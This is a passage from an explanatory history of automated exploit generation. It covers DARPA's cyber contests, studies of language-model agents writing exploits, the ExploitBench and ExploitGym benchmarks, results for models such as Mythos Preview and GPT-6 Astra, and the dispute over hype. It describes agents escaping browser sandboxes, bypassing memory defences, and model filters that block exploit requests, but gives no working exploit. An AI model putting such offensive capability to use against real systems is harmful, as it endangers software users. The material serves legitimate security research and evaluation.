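Meanwhile, much of the money and effort went into finding and fixing flaws. ForAllSecure, which had won the Cyber Grand Challenge, built its business on software testing, using fuzzing to look for bugs in customers' code and APIs. The Stack's *Bugcrowd swoops on fuzzing firm Mayhem Security* mentions an early $45 million contract with the US Department of Defense and $36 million raised from investors. The company later renamed itself Mayhem Security. On 4 November 2025, Bugcrowd, which pays outside hackers to report flaws in its clients' software, announced that it had bought the company (SiliconANGLE, *Bugcrowd acquires AI security startup Mayhem*, 2025). Mayhem had 11 employees by then (CRN, *Bugcrowd Acquires Mayhem Security To Boost Autonomous App Testing*).

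A company fixing its own program usually needs only an input that causes a crash, so it has little commercial use for a finished exploit except to decide what to fix first.

DARPA made a similar choice with its next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge of 2023 to 2025. Entrants again built machines that worked without human help, but these worked on real open-source software in C and Java and had access to commercial language models. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest written partly by participants and organisers, describes 48 scored tasks drawn from projects such as the download tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. The largest project had 4.9 million lines of code. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models, and the machines ran for about 143 hours.

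The organisers planted 63 flaws, most of them written by hand in imitation of old ones, so that the language models would not have met them in training. The scoring shows what DARPA wanted:

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Input that triggers a flaw | 1 to 2 |
| Patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| Correct verdict on a warning from another analysis tool | 0.5 to 1 |
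| Grouping of findings about the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

Late submissions earned about half as much as immediate ones. Unlike in 2016, a crash was enough to prove a flaw, and nobody had to produce an exploit.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven machines together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). An earlier version of the announcement put the number of planted flaws at 70. The machines also found 18 real flaws and produced patches for 11. The average cost was about $152 per task. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize.

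At the semifinal a year earlier, the machines had found 22 planted flaws (37% of the total) and patched 15 (25%), according to DARPA (2024). The improvement is large, but some of it may come from a rule change. In the semifinal, a machine had to prove a flaw itself before it could get credit for patching it, which held back machines that were good at repair but poor at discovery. The final dropped this requirement.

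The language models' contribution is also hard to measure because every team ran ordinary fuzzers in parallel. Six teams had models write small programs that generated inputs for the fuzzers. Zhang and colleagues count five teams that also used models to produce inputs aimed directly at flaws, while the other two relied on fuzzing for this. Still, the contest was a much more realistic test of defence than the one in 2016, though it offers almost no evidence either way about exploit generation.

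### The first language-model results

In April 2024, between the start of that contest and its semifinal, Fang, Bindu and colleagues made the first widely noticed claim that a language model could write exploits by itself, in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. They built an agent, a model that works in a loop with tools and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. A 91-line program connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to a web browser, a search engine, a command line and a way to write and run code. They tested the agent on 15 n-days, which are flaws already disclosed, in their own running copies of real software.

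Given the public description of each flaw, the GPT-4 agent exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) within five attempts. A single attempt succeeded 40% of the time. Nine other models, including GPT-3.5, exploited none. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one (7%), although it identified five. Fang and colleagues estimated the cost at $8.80 per successful exploit, compared with $25 for a human expert.

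The main objection was that public exploits already existed for such flaws. An agent with a search engine could have found one, or a detailed explanation, and adapted it, which is useful to an attacker but a much smaller achievement than working out an exploit. Memory alone cannot explain the result, because the agent exploited nine of the eleven flaws that became public after GPT-4's training data ended, but it could still have found help with those nine by searching. The drop to 7% without the description doesn't rule out searching either, because removing the description also removes the best thing to search for. Settling the question would require testing the agent with the description but without the search engine.

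The sample matters even more for the history of exploit generation, because none of the flaws in it required corrupting memory. The agent never had to arrange a heap or discover a randomised address. Most of the flaws were in websites and web applications, where an attack might mean entering a database command in a form. The result showed that a model could carry out a long series of actions against real software, about 100 in one case, but it gave little evidence about the problems that had held up Heelan and the others.

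*Good News for Script Kiddies?* (Jin, Fu and Li, May 2025) did test memory corruption, with much less impressive results. The study used five exercises from a university security course, including a stack overflow and a format-string flaw, and replaced the names of variables and functions with meaningless ones so that models could not simply recall published solutions. It tested five models, with another model suggesting improvements for up to 15 rounds. None produced a working exploit for any of the altered exercises. Some apparently succeeded on the originals, which suggests that they relied on memorized solutions or on clues in the names.

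The best model, GPT-4o, usually made only one or two mistakes per exercise. In an exercise on reusing a program's existing library code, every attempt got the distance between the buffer and the return address wrong. AEG had measured that distance in 2011 by running the program. In the procedure Jin and colleagues describe, the models only exchanged text and could not run an attempt to see where it failed.

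The two studies are hard to compare because GPT-4 had tools and was tested mostly on web flaws, while the later models had no tools and were tested on memory flaws. Three of the five later models were also small enough to run on an ordinary computer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out during the 2025 study, and Jin and colleagues left testing them for later work.

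## Language-model agents that write exploits, 2026

The models in the 2025 study could not run the exploits they wrote, but an agent can. It reads the source code, writes a trial exploit, runs it, examines the crash in a debugger and revises. Unlike a solver, it cannot guarantee an answer or prove that a path cannot work. But it needs no formula written in advance, and it can change its plan halfway, for instance when a leaked address makes a new approach possible. This suits Heelan's description of exploits as programs with several phases. An automatic check, like AEG's final one, tests whether the exploit works, so failed attempts waste only time and money.

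### Heelan's experiment with QuickJS

In January 2026 Heelan built agents on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to write exploits for a flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. The flaw was a zero-day that another of his agents had found, so there was no exploit to copy. Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* reports that the agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits across six scenarios, which differed in their defences and in the goal, such as opening a shell or writing a file. GPT-5.2 solved all six and Opus 4.5 solved four.

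Both agents first turned the flaw into a general ability to read and change the interpreter's memory. Most challenges took less than an hour. Heelan capped each run at 30 million tokens, the word fragments AI companies charge for. That many tokens cost about $30 with Opus 4.5.

Only the hardest task needed more. GPT-5.2 had to write a given text to a file in a version of QuickJS from which Heelan had removed every file-handling function. Address randomisation, non-executable memory, control-flow integrity and a sandbox were all active. It succeeded by chaining seven calls to existing library functions, a method Heelan had not seen before. The run took just over three hours and cost about $50, or about $150 including the other agents he ran in parallel.

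To check for success in the shell scenario, Heelan's test program waited for a network connection. QuickJS normally cannot open network connections or start other programs, so only a working exploit could cause that connection.

This went well beyond *Gollum*, which had needed help with address randomisation and could not bypass control-flow integrity. Heelan's budget ran out before the models stopped finding solutions. He concluded that a group's ability to develop exploits would soon depend on how many tokens it could use rather than how many hackers it employed. He thought exploit writing was ideal for this because an agent can search offline, fail any number of times, and check its own results. He was less sure about moving through a victim's network, where one mistake can alert the defenders and end the operation.

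He cautioned that QuickJS is far simpler than the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, with at most a tenth as much code. He also noted that the agents used known gaps in the defences, as human exploit writers usually do, and did not break any defence in a new way, although the complete exploits were new.

### Two benchmarks on harder software

The first caveat soon stopped applying. In May, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested agents on 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. David Brumley had earlier worked on AEG and Mayhem. The agent received the source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, but no crash input. The usual defences stayed on, including V8's sandbox, which confines a corrupted JavaScript object to one region of memory. An attacker therefore has to gain primitives inside that region and then find a way out of it.

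Lee and Brumley graded 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own code. To test whether an exploit could read memory, for example, their grader hid a random number and checked whether the exploit returned it. The grader repeated each test with three different heap layouts, so an exploit with a fixed address would fail. Agents submitted 429 exploits with fixed addresses, and none earned credit. Each model had three runs per flaw, with up to 300 turns in each run. A turn was one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. The table counts the flaws on which a model reached each stage in at least one run.

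| Model | Triggered the flaw | Primitives inside the sandbox | Primitives outside it | Code execution | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 |

Mythos Preview was an Anthropic model available only to selected organisations. None of the eight public models reached code execution in the main test, though GPT-5.5 reached it on one flaw in a side test with OpenAI's own coding tool, at a cost of $17.80.

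Public write-ups exist for such flaws, and an agent could reuse a method from memory even though random heap layouts prevent it from reusing an address. Still, memory doesn't seem to explain everything. In one case, Mythos Preview carried out a plan that Lee had once discussed with the writer of an earlier exploit for the same flaw. The two had dismissed the plan as too complicated, and Lee knew of no public description of it.

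*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) was much broader, with 898 cases: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent started with a crash input and a description, but no patch, and had two hours. To succeed, it had to read a secret that only unauthorised code could reach. A second agent then judged whether the exploit had used the intended flaw.

With the main defences off, Mythos Preview solved 157 cases and GPT-5.5 solved 120. GPT-5.4 came third with 54, and no other model solved more than 15. Wang and colleagues then switched the defences on and repeated only the solved cases. Mythos Preview still solved 45 and GPT-5.5 solved 21. The old defences stopped most of these exploits, but no earlier generator could have got past them 45 times. Eleven of the 66 successes with the defences on were in the kernel, where tools like KOOBE had treated bypassing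 them as out of scope.

The raw totals somewhat understate the models' ability, because many of the flaws probably cannot give an attacker control at all. The benchmark's creators privately estimated that 60–70% of the flaws could do so with defences off, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). GPT-5.5 captured 90 further secrets through flaws other than the intended one, and Mythos Preview captured 69. Sometimes an agent declared the given flaw useless and looked for a new one.

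In one of its successes, GPT-5.4 needed several steps to turn a crash input into an exploit. The input it received crashed only a debugging version of V8 and caused a harmless error in the normal one. The agent worked out what had triggered the fault and found a variant that read memory out of bounds in the normal version. It built on that to achieve code execution, but failed when the defences were turned back on.

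*ExploitGym* also tests Heelan's argument about tokens. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit to six hours, Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still adding exploits well past two hours. More tokens help only if the model is good enough to use them, which Heelan had also assumed.

### Who ran the tests

Both benchmarks have close ties to the companies whose models they rank. Brumley also works for Bugcrowd, which bought Mayhem Security. Anthropic gave Lee and Brumley free use of its models, and they wrote that the company had no involvement in the measurements. But Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, reported that the company ran all the Claude trials itself and sent the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. These accounts are hard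 to reconcile. Automatic grading makes wrong scores unlikely, but a company can still put more effort into running its own model than others would.

*ExploitGym* lists authors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google alongside the academics who designed it. Anthropic again ran the Mythos Preview trials. Cheng and colleagues wrote that every model received the same prompts, but Wang and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview received an extra file of instructions. Only a Claude-based judge assessed Mythos Preview's exploits, while two judges from different companies assessed those of most other models. In a check against human experts, the Claude judge made two mistakes in 58 cases, both times accepting an exploit for the wrong flaw. None of this could plausibly explain the gap between Mythos Preview and the older Claude models, but its lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain.

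### Later models and a perfect score

On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 78.5% for the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 70% for Claude Opus 5. These scores include credit for intermediate steps, so Sol did not necessarily exploit 78.5% of the flaws, but a perfect score requires code execution on all 41 flaws.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warned that Astra's exposure to historical flaws might have inflated the number. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one from the following year, and used that instead.

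The company therefore collected 20 serious V8 flaws from June to August 2026, all disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on these, and Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% with looser limits. Astra's fall from 100% to 39% is a reason to be wary of testing with old flaws, but it doesn't measure how much Astra had remembered, because the new test also required exploits against official Chrome releases and some of the 20 flaws may not allow code execution. During the test, Astra also found and used two zero-days, which it could not have recalled from its training data.

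Astra scored 42.4% on a revised *ExploitGym* with 869 cases, compared with 30.3% for Sol and 30.4% for the less restricted version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI ran its own models without the benchmark's time limit, though it thought this made little difference.

### Agents that give up too soon

Lee and Brumley argued that the public models were limited by reasoning rather than budget, because failed runs did not cluster at the 300-turn limit. Another explanation is that the agents gave up. Wang and colleagues noticed that Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often quit early after declaring a flaw unexploitable. Unlike a solver's proof that no solution exists, such a declaration is a judgment that may be wrong.

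In *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (November 2026), Kang, Gwon and Park tested what happens when an agent has to continue. They ran two models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, on ExploitBench with up to 2,000 turns. Left alone, the agents ended more than 90% of runs themselves. When the test program told them to continue, the average number of graded steps they completed rose from 3.1 to 4.9 for DeepSeek and from 3.0 to 5.4 for MiMo.

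The gains shrank as the runs went on. Part of the cause seemed to be the summary that a model writes when its working memory fills up and it has to start afresh. An agent tended to stop sooner if its summary described a step as impossible. Kang and colleagues had the models record such conclusions as unproven, and restarted an agent from a summary whenever it kept trying to quit.

With both changes, MiMo's score rose from 32.4% to 67.0% on the 21 flaws that Mythos Preview had exploited with or without coaching. MiMo reached code execution on five of these flaws and DeepSeek on two. Before the changes, neither had reached it on any of them. The average run cost $14.56 with MiMo and $2.82 with DeepSeek.

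MiMo scored higher than the 58.6% that Kang and colleagues calculated for GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 had only 300 turns. Comparing different runs of the same model is more useful, and suggests that the May results for public models were too low. It also supports Heelan's view that more tokens produce more exploits, up to a point.

### Beyond the benchmarks

In both benchmarks, the agent starts with a known flaw. Heelan had complained in January that tests on old flaws reveal little about whether models can find and exploit new ones in well-defended software, and had urged companies to test that directly. OpenAI did so with Astra. The company's experts gave the model the source code of a browser and an operating-system kernel, ordinary research tools and up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas.

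After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that this build lacked some of the normal defences. Astra needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Opening a web page file then let the attack escape the browser's sandbox and run commands on the computer, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra took less than 12 hours to find new flaws in the kernel and gain full control from an ordinary user account.

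In 2019 Heelan and his colleagues said they were several steps from automatic attacks on something like Chrome. Astra seems to have completed those steps and also found the flaws. OpenAI withheld the product names and the details to protect users, so outsiders cannot yet check the result.

Irregular, a security company that OpenAI engaged, got less dramatic results when it tried Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones. Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the top difficulty category, and OpenAI acknowledged that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular may have defined "hardened" more strictly than OpenAI did, or allowed less time. Either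 way, OpenAI's two successes show what Astra can do with a great deal of computing, but not how often it would succeed.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts agents on simulated networks and tests whether they can find and carry out every step of an attack on their own. According to Epoch AI, by June Mythos Preview had completed the attack on one of these networks, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model had failed all 10.

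AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could exploit systems with weak security. AISI left hardened networks, and networks with active monitoring and defenders, for later tests. This omission matters for Heelan's argument because he expected agents to have trouble where a mistake gets them caught.

### The argument over hype

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, saying it was too dangerous for general release. Some experts did not believe it. The security writer Bruce Schneier called the affair a marketing stunt, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, dismissed the reaction as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could do similar things.

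Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June and separated two claims that had been conflated in the dispute. It found a clear jump in exploit writing. Its index, which combines about fifteen security benchmarks, put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Some people who saw no difference between the two models had relied on results from an early version of Mythos Preview, or on tests where both models scored near the maximum.

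Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was an advance in finding flaws. In May, the number of serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 large organisations was 262% above its 2025 level. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of its models to look for them, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with similar spending. The security startup AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, which other AI tools had already searched. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that the model was notably better than its predecessors.

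LeCun's objection therefore has some force for discovery but very little for exploitation. The cheaper models from May could not do what Mythos Preview did in the same tests with the same number of turns. By November, Kang and colleagues had gotten a cheap model to do some of it, but that model was newer and ran for much longer.

Epoch AI noted that some sceptics also questioned the effect on actual attacks, pointing out that GPT-5.5 had seemed to match Mythos Preview on a range of tests and that no catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's release. Lee and Brumley warned against reading their scores as a rate of successful attacks, because a real attacker may have to get past security software and may not know exactly which version of a program the target is running.

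The lack of a catastrophe is less reassuring than it sounds, because it may be due partly to the companies' limits on what most people could do with their models. Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI's normal filters blocked every one of GPT-5.5's attempts to write an exploit under the standard prompt, and Astra's public version refuses such requests at launch. These restrictions do not apply to someone running a downloaded model.
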